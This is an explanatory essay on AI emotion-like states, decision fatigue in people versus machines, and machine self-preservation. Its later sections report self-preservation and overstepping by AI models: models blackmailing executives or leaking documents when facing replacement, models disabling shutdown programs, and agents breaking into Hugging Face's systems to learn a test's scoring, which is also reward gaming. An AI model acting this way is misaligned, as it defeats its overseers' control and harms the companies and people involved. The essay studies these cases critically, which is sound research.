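Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept evidence of lasting changes in several parts of a model's processing. Each change that they attribute to fear has a possible counterpart in a language model:

| Effect of fear on a person | A comparable result in a language model |
|---|---|
| Attention narrows to the threat | The model gives more weight to words about the threat and less to other relevant words |
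| Decisions speed up | The model writes less reasoning before it chooses |
| The urge to escape grows | The model becomes more likely to abandon or avoid tasks of many kinds |
| The changes last until the danger passes | The changes continue through unrelated steps, then fade when the problem is solved |

Researchers would also have to show that the emotional state causes these changes. For example, they could let a programming agent fail repeatedly, measure all four effects, and then remove the "desperate" vector to see whether the effects disappear.

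Some evidence links emotion to attention, but it concerns emotion in the text that a model reads. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B gave emotional words in a user's message 1.89 times as much attention as other words. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) predicted the emotional tone of a passage from a model's attention pattern alone. Any system that has to reply to an upset user would probably attend to the upsetting words, so neither result shows that a state of the model itself redirected its attention.

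The evidence about speed comes from *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used steering to add different amounts of emotion to the model Qwen3-8B. Very strong arousal tended to make the model stop reasoning early. This looks like a hurried decision, but the researchers imposed the arousal, whereas Goldenberg and Gross want to see a situation produce it.

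Some of Anthropic's results suggest that an emotional pattern can last beyond the words that caused it. In one test, a user said their marriage had lately been either "really hard" or "really good", and the same description of an anniversary party followed in both versions. The model's activity while processing that description still differed between the two. The rise and fall of "desperate" during the programming task also looks like an emotional episode, but the vector might only have been responding to each new report of failure. Researchers could test this by interrupting the agent after its tenth failure and asking it to make an unrelated choice, such as which of two gambles to take. If the failures changed its choice, the effect would be closer to that of anger on a person who makes a bad purchase.

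### Emotion and choice in small models

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), Lin, Du and colleagues made emotion vectors from real people's written descriptions of events. They added these vectors to more than 20 models, most with about four billion adjustable values or fewer. The models then made choices in seven well-known games about cooperation, bargaining and bidding. To make the games less familiar, the researchers turned them into stories based on people's jobs or on episodes from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II.

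They measured how far each emotion moved a choice:

drift = |choice with the emotion − neutral choice| ÷ range of possible choices

Suppose a model could offer another player anything from $0 to $10, and an emotion changed its offer from $4 to $6. The drift would be 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. A second measure, aligned drift, would be +0.2 if studies of people predict that the emotion raises offers and −0.2 if they predict that it lowers them. The table shows the averages for four models that answered without writing out any reasoning.

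| | Drift with emotion vectors | Drift with random vectors | Aligned drift with emotion vectors | Aligned drift with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.074 | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.203 | 0.211 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

The random vectors moved the models' choices at least as far as the emotion vectors did, so most of the movement probably came from disturbing the models rather than from emotion. Emotion seems to account for only a small shift in the direction that studies of people predict, and Gemma barely showed even that. These results suggest a more cautious conclusion than that of Lin and colleagues, who conclude that emotion systematically affects these models' choices but is an unstable way to control them.

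The results were most human-like when models had to accept or refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. Llama's aligned drift in this role was 0.309. In a game where players can keep raising their bids to avoid admitting a loss, several models moved slightly in the opposite direction from people.

Of 23 models, 18 had a larger drift when they reasoned step by step before choosing, although we might expect reasoning to correct an emotional bias. Lin and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives an early bias more chances to build up. However, reasoning also increased the drift caused by random vectors in all four models in the table, so it may make models more sensitive to any disturbance.

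### Paying to punish unfairness

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, studied anger and punishment without adding vectors. They compared four models with 1,159 adults in a game about fairness. One player divided 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10. An observer with 10 points could give up between 0 and 9 of them to take away everything the first player had kept.

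The researchers set up 4,068 AI agents as observers, 1,017 for each model, and gave each agent the age, gender and personality scores of a real participant. Agents and people rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were after seeing the split and again after deciding.

People punished more when the split was less fair and less when punishing took more of their own points. The models punished much more often overall. They mostly accepted equal splits but punished a split of 16 to 14 almost as readily as one of 20 to 10. The number of points they had to give up also affected their decisions less than it affected people's. In a 16–14 split, one player keeps one point more than a fair share, but punishing that player could take 9 of the observer's 10 points.

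Three of the four models punished more when their emotion ratings were more negative, and this link was stronger than in people. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the exception, and it even punished more when punishment cost more. In o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned before answering, punishment depended heavily on emotion but was more sensitive to cost than in the other two models.

To test whether emotion caused the punishment, Liu and colleagues had the agents play again without rating their emotions, and the agents punished less. The researchers conclude that an emotion-like state guides the models' decisions and that this link doesn't come only from the models' training text.

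The experiment doesn't establish either point. After a model rates its emotion as very negative, its context contains an angry statement, and in human writing such statements often come before punishment. The model could continue that pattern without any separate internal state. The models' disregard for cost also has a simple explanation. Human participants received a little money for their points, but the points were worth nothing to a model.

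### Learning emotional patterns from text

Sofroniew and colleagues think that Claude learned its emotional patterns mostly from human writing. A model can better predict what an angry customer will write next if it can represent anger, and a desperate character in a novel makes different choices from a calm one. Developers can't specify how the assistant should react to everything, so the model plays the assistant as a character, which Anthropic compares to method acting, and fills the gaps with what it has learned about people.

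Later training made patterns such as "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Claude, and high-intensity ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

Two attempts to replicate part of the study support this account. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) examined a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. As in Claude, its emotion vectors differed mainly in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions were. The vectors' positions on this scale correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reported correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two small models. In both studies, the difference between intense and mild emotions was harder to recover reliably.

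These studies show that models from different developers arrange emotions in similar ways, and that training as an assistant isn't necessary for this. But Hollowell found some of the same arrangement even in a model's representations of single words. Neither study steered a model with the vectors, so neither tested whether they would make it blackmail someone or cheat.

Sofroniew and colleagues expect that models have learned to represent hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort in the same way. They focused on emotions because assistants often express enthusiasm or frustration but rarely talk as if they were hungry unless playing a role.

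This is a problem for the steadiness claim. A loan officer may fear losing her job because she needs the pay. A language model doesn't need pay, but its training text includes many accounts of people who feared losing their jobs and did something desperate. It can learn from those accounts how a desperate person behaves and then behave similarly when a task resembles their situation. So a system without bodily needs may still make choices distorted in the ways that emotion distorts human choices.

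It is less clear how often this happens outside staged tests. Anthropic's researchers produced large effects by strengthening the vectors, but when Ho and colleagues gave small models angry scenes, the scenes had no consistent effect on the models' card choices.

### Has an emotional state ever improved a model's decisions?

The experiments by Sun and colleagues come closest to showing a benefit. They steered Qwen3-8B along three scales: valence (from unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (how intense the emotion is) and dominance (how much in control a person with the emotion feels). They also built an agent from the model, with separate parts to make plans, judge them and carry them out.

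The agent completed the most tasks with mild emotions. Its success rate was higher than in the neutral setting by 16.0 per cent with slightly unpleasant valence, 16.7 per cent with slightly raised arousal and 28.0 per cent with slightly raised dominance. Stronger emotion in either direction made it less successful. Psychologists have described a similar pattern in people, who often perform best with moderate arousal.

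However, these figures exaggerate the benefit because they compare neutral with whichever setting turned out best. Suppose emotion has no effect, so an agent's true success rate is 30 per cent at every setting, and researchers try 100 tasks at each of four emotional settings. If luck affects each setting independently, the best of the four scores will average about 35 per cent, which would look like an improvement of about 16 per cent over neutral.

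Sun and colleagues checked their method on a logic test by altering random features of the model's activity instead of the emotional ones. Scores varied 71 per cent less across the settings. This suggests that the emotional features had an effect beyond that of altering random features, but the variation includes both the harm from strong emotion and any benefit from mild emotion.

The best setting also depended on the task. Slightly unpleasant valence produced the most workable plans, but slightly pleasant valence worked best for choosing the final answer. A developer would therefore have to know which emotion suited a task before starting it. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions that a user expresses, where different questions benefited from different emotional openings. For a convincing test, researchers would need to choose the emotion in advance,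 try it on new tasks, and compare it with a neutral setting and a random vector.

Anthropic's "calm" vector made the model blackmail and cheat less. But this may only be because calm counteracts desperation, so it doesn't show that a model with emotional patterns makes better decisions than one without them.

Blackmail increased when the researchers reduced the "nervous" vector. Some nervousness may have been discouraging the model from blackmail, much as Damasio thinks a sinking feeling can put someone off a bad business partner. Alternatively, reducing any vector by that much might disturb the model's judgement.

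Researchers could look for a benefit in the Tylenol example, where the model's activity resembles fear before anyone steers it. They could remove the "afraid" vector, or a random vector of the same size for comparison, and see how the model replies to the cheerful user who has taken 8,000 milligrams. If it gave fewer warnings only when the "afraid" vector was removed, the pattern would be helping it recognise or respond to danger.

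## Does having no bodily needs make AI systems more reliable?

Language models may have learned patterns that work like fear or desperation, but they don't get hungry or tired. According to the steadiness claim, they should therefore work as well at midnight as at nine in the morning, and without a survival instinct they should have no motive to act against the people who use them.

A system could have either advantage, consistent performance or acceptance of being switched off, without the other. The value of tireless work also depends on how much hunger and fatigue impair people's performance, which is less certain than it seems.

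### The Israeli parole study

The best-known evidence that bodily states distort expert decisions comes from parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two breaks to eat, a late-morning snack and lunch. Judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of the day and almost none by the end of the first session. The rate returned to about 65 per cent after the snack, then fell and recovered in the same way around lunch.

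Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tires judges, and that tired judges choose the easiest option, which is to refuse the prisoner's request. Refusals did take less work, averaging 5.2 minutes compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. The pattern of rulings remained after the researchers accounted for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, earlier prison terms, and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to.

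The researchers did not measure hunger, though people often cite the study as proof that hungry judges are harsh. A meal break also gives a judge some rest and perhaps a better mood. The number of cases a judge had already decided predicted refusals better than the minutes that had passed, which suggests that deciding cases strained judges more than going without food did. This evidence is weak, however, because the two numbers rise together.

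### Were the later cases weaker?

The fatigue explanation assumes that prisoners who appeared late in a session had cases as good as those who appeared early. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) doubted this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, after collecting 227 more decisions and interviewing lawyers, a parole judge, and prison and court staff. They learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer made up about a third of all cases and succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with one.

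If lawyers explained the whole decline, the success rate would fall from 35 per cent when every prisoner had a lawyer to 15 per cent when none did. That is a large drop, but much smaller than the observed fall from 65 per cent to nearly zero. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they took lawyers into account, but Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether it was still as large.

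Glöckner thought the original drop, from 65 to 5 per cent, was too big for mental tiredness to explain. It divides the odds of success by about 35, whereas a joint study by 23 laboratories, with 2,142 participants, found that mental effort had an effect close to zero on self-control. He therefore simulated a perfectly rational judge who never tires, hears cases in random order and decides each on its merits. She has a rough time limit for each session, and if the next case looks too long to finish, she leaves it until after the break.

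The simulated judge's success rates fell much as the real ones did, because favourable rulings take longer. Suppose five minutes remain before lunch. In the simulation, about 12 per cent of the cases that will succeed are short enough to fit, compared with 46 per cent of those that will fail. Out of 100 possible next cases, 36 would succeed and 64 would fail, so about 4 successful ones (36 × 0.12) and about 29 unsuccessful ones (64 × 0.46) would fit. The success rate just before lunch would therefore be about 13 per cent, although the judge's standards haven't changed. The long case she put off then comes first in the next session, which raises the success rate there.

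This explanation requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew no details of it in advance. Glöckner thinks that a thick file or the presence of a lawyer might be enough of a clue. When he simulated a judge who couldn't estimate the length of the next case, the drop disappeared. It came back only when he assumed that neighbouring rulings tend to be alike and also left out the last 5 per cent of cases in each session, as the original study had done.

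Newer data from the same parole system suggest a real but smaller effect. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 rulings and kept the cases at the ends of sessions. The success rate fell from about 60 to about 30 per cent. Lawyers did not explain the decline, and the researchers found little sign that judges were managing their time as Glöckner proposed. The study is a discussion paper, and it isn't an independent confirmation because two of its four authors had worked on the original study.

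Meier and colleagues also found that prisoners who got parole because they happened to appear early were less likely to return to prison than comparable prisoners who appeared late and were refused. If the order of cases was as arbitrary as the researchers believe, the extra refusals late in a session kept people in prison without making them less likely to reoffend.

### Do other professionals decide worse as the day goes on?

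American judges show a weaker and less consistent pattern. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, examined 96,318 hearings in a large city, where 41 judges decided whether to release people before trial or impose conditions such as bail. After adjusting for differences between cases, they found the release rate fell by about 6 percentage points in the hours before lunch and again before dinner. It did not rise after either meal and stayed almost constant for the rest of the shift. If hunger or tiredness had caused the decline, food and an hour's rest should have reversed some of it.

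Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran a more careful test with 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical phone line. They committed to their predictions and methods before they had access to the data. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their usual urgency rating for that kind of complaint, and to rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

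The morning and afternoon shifts overlap, so the researchers could compare nurses about six and a half hours into their shift with nurses who had just started, while both took calls from the same pool of patients. They also compared calls just before a break with calls just after it. Each of the four main tests used about 2,800 to 9,600 calls. In every test, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it had the predicted effect. The nurses had software to guide their assessments, which may have helped, and the researchers did not ask them how tired they felt.

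Andersson and colleagues also found that nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1 per cent at around midnight. This is probably because people who ring at midnight have more urgent problems, though the pattern could easily be mistaken for an effect of fatigue.

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of about two million visits to Israeli military clinics, has the same problem. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4 per cent of visits at eight in the morning but only 8.0 per cent at four in the afternoon. The researchers consider this evidence of fatigue, but soldiers who feel too ill to work may go to the clinic earlier in the day. Antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections, which earlier research had linked to tired doctors, showed no consistent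 trend over the day.

### Lost sleep and medical errors

There is better evidence that going without sleep causes mistakes. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* describes a randomised trial in critical-care units, in which abolishing shifts of 24 hours or more reduced serious medical errors. It also analyses 17,003 monthly reports from 2,737 first-year doctors across the United States. In months with one to four of these long shifts, the doctors' odds of reporting a serious error due to fatigue were 3.5 times as high as in months with none. With five or more, they were 7.5 times as high.

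The study compared doctors with themselves, so the result can't be due to careless doctors working more long shifts. But the figures may be too high, because a doctor who has been up all night is more likely to blame fatigue for a mistake that would have happened anyway. *Assessment of Physician Sleep and Wellness, Burnout, and Clinically Significant Medical Errors* found a smaller difference among 7,538 physicians. Those most impaired by sleep problems had about twice the odds of reporting a significant error as those with little impairment, after the researchers accounted for burnout.

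Researchers disagree about whether the number of hours slept matters most. *Multivariate analysis of the impact of sleep and working hours* linked sleeping less than six hours to more errors among medical residents (doctors in specialist training). *Association of sleep quality with duty hours, mental health, and medical errors* found no clear link between hours of sleep and errors among residents in Japan, but those with moderate to severe insomnia had nearly twice the odds of serious errors. All of these surveys rely on doctors to report their own mistakes.

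Shorter shifts don't always help doctors. According to *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a review of earlier research, residents on shorter shifts had fewer lapses of attention in some trials but were just as sleepy or tired in others. According to *Formal guidelines from an expert panel*, residents in children's intensive care units made 53 per cent more serious errors when their shifts lasted less than 16 hours. The difference disappeared after researchers accounted for how many patients each doctor had. Giving each doctor more work can apparently cancel the benefit of rest.

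A machine that needs no sleep should therefore have its clearest advantage over someone who has worked through the night. Its advantage over a loan officer at the end of an ordinary day is probably much smaller. She may be tired by the fortieth application, but after about 26 calls the Swedish nurses gave much the same ratings as colleagues who had just arrived.

### Are AI agents steady?

An AI agent can read thousands of applications without getting tired. If it starts each one in a fresh session, the earlier applications have no effect on it. But two fresh sessions with the same application can produce different results.

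The software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. Two runs of the same agent can therefore begin with slightly different sentences, which can lead one run to open the right file and the other to spend an hour on the wrong one. Developers can reduce the randomness, but an agent that always gives the same answer will also repeat the same mistake.

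Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured this variation in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They gave 15 models the same tasks, with the instructions either in one message or spread over several turns of a conversation. Average performance was 39 per cent lower in the conversations. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models often made an early guess about what the user wanted and then stuck to it.

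Models can also do worse when they are given more text to read. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models on simple tasks with increasingly long inputs. One task was to copy a string of repeated words with a single different word somewhere in it. Accuracy fell as the string grew, though a longer string takes no more intelligence to copy.

An AI agent usually adds its actions and their results to the text it reads, so its input gets longer as it works. This leads to mistakes that can look like tiredness. To remedy this, developers can start a new session with a short summary of the work so far, which takes less time than sleep, although the agent may then lack a detail the summary left out.

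Those two studies tested older models, but more recent results also show a gap between what a model can do and what it does dependably. Many of the models in *KellyBench*, for instance, discussed the Kelly rule and then didn't follow it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured the gap on tasks of different lengths. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

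In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimates Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more for a 50 per cent success rate, but only about 3 hours for 80 per cent. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

Many jobs require a much higher success rate than 80 per cent. METR estimates horizons by fitting a curve in which a model's odds of success rise as tasks get shorter. If we treat the 16-hour estimate as exact, cutting the task length by a factor of 5.3, to 3 hours, raises the odds from even to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the same relationship continued, another cut of that size would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, on tasks of about 34 minutes, and a further cut would give 98.5 per cent on tasks of about 6 minutes. METR did not measure these last two rates, and the extrapolation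 is rough, but it suggests why a model that can do two days of someone's work may still need supervision on a half-hour task.

These horizons don't directly measure how much a model varies from one run to the next. A model with a 50 per cent success rate might always complete the same half of the tasks and fail the rest. The horizons also don't show that a person would be more dependable on the same tasks.

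### Failing without getting tired

An agent that works equally well from beginning to end can still do worse on longer tasks, because they give it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task. It will complete a 10-step task about 90 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 10), but a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time.

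If the agent finds and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, the chance of an uncorrected one falls to 0.1 per cent a step, and it will complete the 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time. For long tasks, then, finding mistakes can matter more than not getting tired, and a tired lawyer who rereads a contract may do better than an AI agent that never checks its work.

Consistency can make some errors worse. If a loan program wrongly marks down people who have recently moved house, it will do so every time. Human loan officers would make mistakes too, but different ones, so an applicant turned down by one officer could try another. When many banks use the same model, an applicant may get the same wrong answer from all of them.

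### Does a machine need a survival instinct to resist shutdown?

The other supposed advantage is that AI systems may lack the drive to survive or seek power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people wrongly expect intelligent machines to seek power because the most intelligent animals they know are humans. Humans descend from social primates that had to survive and compete for status, so natural selection gave them both intelligence and a desire to dominate. A machine can be intelligent without that desire. AI systems did not evolve under these pressures, so Zador and LeCun see no reason why they would have a survival instinct unless someone built one in.

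AI agents lack many ordinary human motives for wrongdoing. An accountant may steal because he is in debt, or sabotage the books because his employer humiliated him, whereas an AI agent has no debts and no career. But the agent still works for somebody, and a company may instruct its shopping assistant to recommend the most expensive products even though the assistant itself isn't greedy.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that a machine does not need a survival instinct to try to survive. He imagines a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play chess if it is turned off, so it has a reason to prevent that unless its designers take precautions. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power. Robots with almost any other goal would have the same two reasons.

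Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, but unlike hunger, they depend on reasoning. An animal can feel hungry without understanding that it would die without food, but the chess robot has to work out that being switched off would interfere with its plans. A system too simple to work this out would not resist, so the danger would grow as systems became more capable.

### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, makes the argument with a robot that has been told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. In a public debate with LeCun and Zador in 2019, he described a simple mathematical version. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. The robot will deliver the coffee 98 per cent of the time if it leaves its off switch alone, and every time if it disables the switch first. A robot whose only goal is to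 deliver the coffee will therefore disable the switch, however small the chance of an interruption.

LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. He added that only an incompetent designer would give a powerful machine such a simple goal without safeguards. A designer could, for instance, subtract points for touching the switch. In Russell's example, any penalty worth more than 2 per cent of the coffee's value would be enough.

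The penalty has to be larger if shutdown is more likely. If the robot expected somebody to switch it off half the time, the penalty would have to exceed half the value of the coffee. The designer also has to anticipate what the robot might do instead, since a robot that loses points for touching the switch could lock the kitchen door. LeCun expects engineers to find and fix such problems as they build better machines. Russell doubts that they can list every problem in advance, and he worries that a sufficiently capable machine might prevent them from correcting any they missed.

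Russell proposes making the machine unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Abbeel, shows why this could help. Suppose the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that the coffee would benefit its owner, a gain of 10 points, and a 20 per cent chance that it would make her ill, a loss of 20 points. The owner knows which is true.

- If the robot disables the switch and brings the coffee anyway, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.
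- If it leaves the switch alone, the owner will stop it whenever the coffee would harm her, so it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points.

The robot does better by letting its owner switch it off, because her decision gives it information it lacks. This works only if the robot is uncertain about what she wants and she usually makes good decisions. A robot that was sure she wanted the coffee would gain nothing from leaving its off switch alone, and a robot looking after a toddler would have good reason to ignore some of the toddler's decisions.

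These arguments concern machines that calculate how best to achieve a fixed goal. Language models do not obviously work like that, so researchers have to test whether they behave like Russell's robot.

### Tests with replacement and shutdown

Researchers at Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model handled email for a fictional company and learned either that the company planned to replace it or that the company's new aims conflicted with the model's instructions. Models from every developer sometimes harmed the company, for example by blackmailing an executive or leaking documents. Some did so when only their goal was at risk, without any threat of replacement. Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that strengthening the model's "desperate" pattern made blackmail more common in a similar scenario.

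Palisade Research used a simpler test in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Models worked through a series of simple problems and learned partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Several sometimes altered or disabled the shutdown program so they could finish the problems. Some did this even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

One objection is that the scenarios are artificial. Anthropic's researchers deliberately left the models few ways to protect their goals without doing harm, and put evidence of an affair where they would find it. Real offices rarely offer such an easy opportunity for blackmail. A model might also recognise the situation as a test or a piece of fiction and act as the story seems to require.

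The tests provide some evidence that the model wasn't merely acting out a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real than when it wrote that it was probably a test. We would expect the opposite if it were acting out a story, though what a model writes about the situation may not reflect how it is treating it.

Another objection, mainly to the shutdown test, is that its instructions are ambiguous. A model is told to finish a set of problems and then told that the computer will shut down first, without being told which matters more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind explicitly told the models they tested that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the models stopped resisting. Palisade also found that clearer instructions greatly reduced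 resistance, though not to zero in every model.

If one clear sentence can stop the models from resisting shutdown, they were probably trying to complete the task, not to save themselves. That supports Zador and LeCun's view that they have no survival instinct, but it also supports Russell's argument that a robot told to fetch coffee would disable its off switch just to complete that task. The motive may not matter much to anyone trying to stop the system, because people often give incomplete instructions, and few would think to tell an agent that being switched off takes priority over its task.

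Models may also have learned some of the resistance from human writing, just as they may have learned desperate behaviour. As Zador and LeCun say, AI systems did not evolve, but their training text includes many stories in which people and machines fight to stay alive.

### Harm in pursuit of a score

Agents have also done harm outside these staged scenarios, without any threat to replace them or shut them down. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

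METR inferred this motive from what the agents did and wrote, so it could be mistaken. If METR is right, the agents attacked a real company because finding out how their task was scored could help them with it, and hunger, fear and survival played no part. It would not have helped that, in Boden's phrase, nothing matters to an AI system, because an agent that doesn't care about itself may not care about the company it is attacking either.

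A developer who looked only for signs of self-preservation would have missed this danger. Developers can limit which computers an agent can reach and have people or programs monitor what it does there. These safeguards don't depend on guessing the agent's motive, so they can stop an agent that is trying to get a better score as well as one that is trying to survive.

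## Can a system that needs nothing care about its goals, and would artificial needs help?

Boden's remark that nothing matters to AI systems is the conclusion of an argument about needs. Boden (2018), in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, gave the argument in Cambridge that June and adapted it for *Robot says* soon afterwards. It goes roughly like this:

1. People share certain needs. Boden uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's list, which starts with biological needs such as food and sleep and continues with safety, love and belonging, esteem, and personal growth.
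2. People care about things because of these needs. Their goals differ from person to person, but they accept a goal only in relation to something they need.
3. Only living organisms have needs, because only they exist independently and have to keep themselves going. A program doesn't need company or respect to work well.
4. A computer therefore has no real goals of its own. Whatever it is aiming at, we can explain this by what some person wanted.
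5. So the computer doesn't care what happens, and it won't want to take over the world.

The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes Boden as writing that robots "certainly won't want to" take over and that a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

Boden thought even a simple human goal could serve many needs. A man queuing for rye bread may be hungry, but he may also want to impress a guest with sandwiches, feed someone who is starving, or take part in a religious ritual. She contrasted the program AlphaGo, which felt no satisfaction when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, with Garry Kasparov, who was devastated when a computer beat him at chess in 1997.

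### Is a machine that doesn't care harmless?

The blogger Rhys Taylor, who quotes these passages in *Three rules for any article on AI* (2018), replies that a machine does need things such as power, even if it doesn't want them. Boden could answer that a computer needs power only in the sense that its owner needs it to run. But Taylor also asks why a future machine couldn't have needs of its own, and what is so special about silicon.

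Boden answered that it makes no sense to ascribe needs to artefacts, which comes close to making her conclusion true by definition. Suppose an engineer built a robot that had to find fuel and repair its own joints or else fall apart. Boden would have to accept that this robot had needs, or explain why its falling apart is different from an animal's death. It isn't enough to say that an engineer gave the robot its goals, because people didn't choose their basic goals either. One of Taylor's readers commented that nobody chose to feel hunger any more than a heat-seeking missile chose to seek heat.

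The last step of the argument has a more serious problem, because a machine can do harm without wanting anything. A self-driving car whose only goal is to avoid collisions might achieve it by forcing every other car off the road. Omohundro's chess robot likewise only needs a goal that guides its reasoning, although Boden objected that his argument assumed machines could care about their goals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need to care about their test score either.

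Harvey (2024) agrees with Boden that AI tools have no motivations of their own, and suggests we could blame their risks entirely on the people who use them. That may be right about blame, but it doesn't make the machines less dangerous. A dam that bursts can flood a town even though the dam has no motivations and we blame the company that neglected it.

If a system doesn't care about people, its behaviour depends on what its designers cared about. *Cold equations in the care vacuum*, a reply to Boden's essay, treats designers building their own biases into systems that many people have to use as a bigger concern than machines taking over. Boden did not think AI was harmless. British Academy Review's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* (2018) reports her view that machines might not yet threaten humanity's existence but would bring "very real changes".

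### Caring as behaviour and caring as felt concern

*Robot says* begins with John Marcher, a Henry James character who spends years being helpful and considerate to his friend May Bartram. As Boden retells it, Marcher realises only at the end that May never really mattered to him. So he behaved as though he cared without feeling any concern.

Caring as behaviour means noticing when something goes badly, trying to put it right, and giving up other things to do so. For example, a robot that looks after an elderly man might check that he has taken his pills, come back an hour later if he hasn't, and interrupt its cleaning to call a doctor when he falls. Caring as felt concern means it would also feel upset if he died.

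Functionalists think that having a mind depends on how a system's parts interact, not on whether they are neurons or transistors. On this view, if a goal directs what a system notices, how it plans and how it responds to setbacks, the system really has that goal. Many functionalists also think that feelings depend on organisation, so a machine with the right organisation would have them. Someone can accept the claim about goals without accepting the one about feelings.

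AlphaGo doesn't care much about winning, even by the functionalist's standard. It chose moves that improved its chances, but the result didn't affect what it did afterwards, whereas Kasparov wanted a rematch after losing to Deep Blue. An AI agent that found an error in its report, corrected it and warned everyone who had received the report would behave much more like someone who cares, though it might feel as little as AlphaGo does.

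If the worry is that a machine will hurt people, caring behaviour is what counts. A robot that reliably protects an elderly man is safe for him whether or not it feels anything, and grieving for him would not make it safe if it gave him the wrong pills. But someone who wants a machine as a friend may want it to feel something.

Boden thought AI was largely unsuitable where relationships between people are crucial. She argued that relying on computer carers would betray people's dignity, and quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1976 called such substitutions "simply obscene". She cited research in which one hour a week of personal interaction significantly reduced the distress of lonely people in care. Taylor replies that the benefit should be the same if people merely believe that a robot loves them. Taylor might be right about the distress, but May would probably have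 felt cheated if she had found out that she didn't matter to Marcher.

### Can anything matter to a being that cannot die?

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers don't give a damn. He thought this would prevent them from understanding ordinary language. To understand why an insult hurts, for instance, a reader has to know what it is like to have their pride at stake. *Giving a Damn* (Adams and Browning, 2016) collects essays on his broader view that caring is essential to having a mind.

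Language models now explain insults well, though no one has shown that they feel pride. Haugeland could reply that they only repeat what people who care have written, and that real understanding requires more. But then caring isn't necessary for the abilities he thought computers would lack, and testing whether a machine understands anything becomes much harder.

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that things matter to living beings because their lives are always at risk. A stone can last for a million years without doing anything, but an organism has to keep taking in matter and energy to go on existing, so things in the world can be good or bad for it. Later enactivist philosophers, such as Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, used the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is a molecule like any other, and it is food only because the bacterium needs it.

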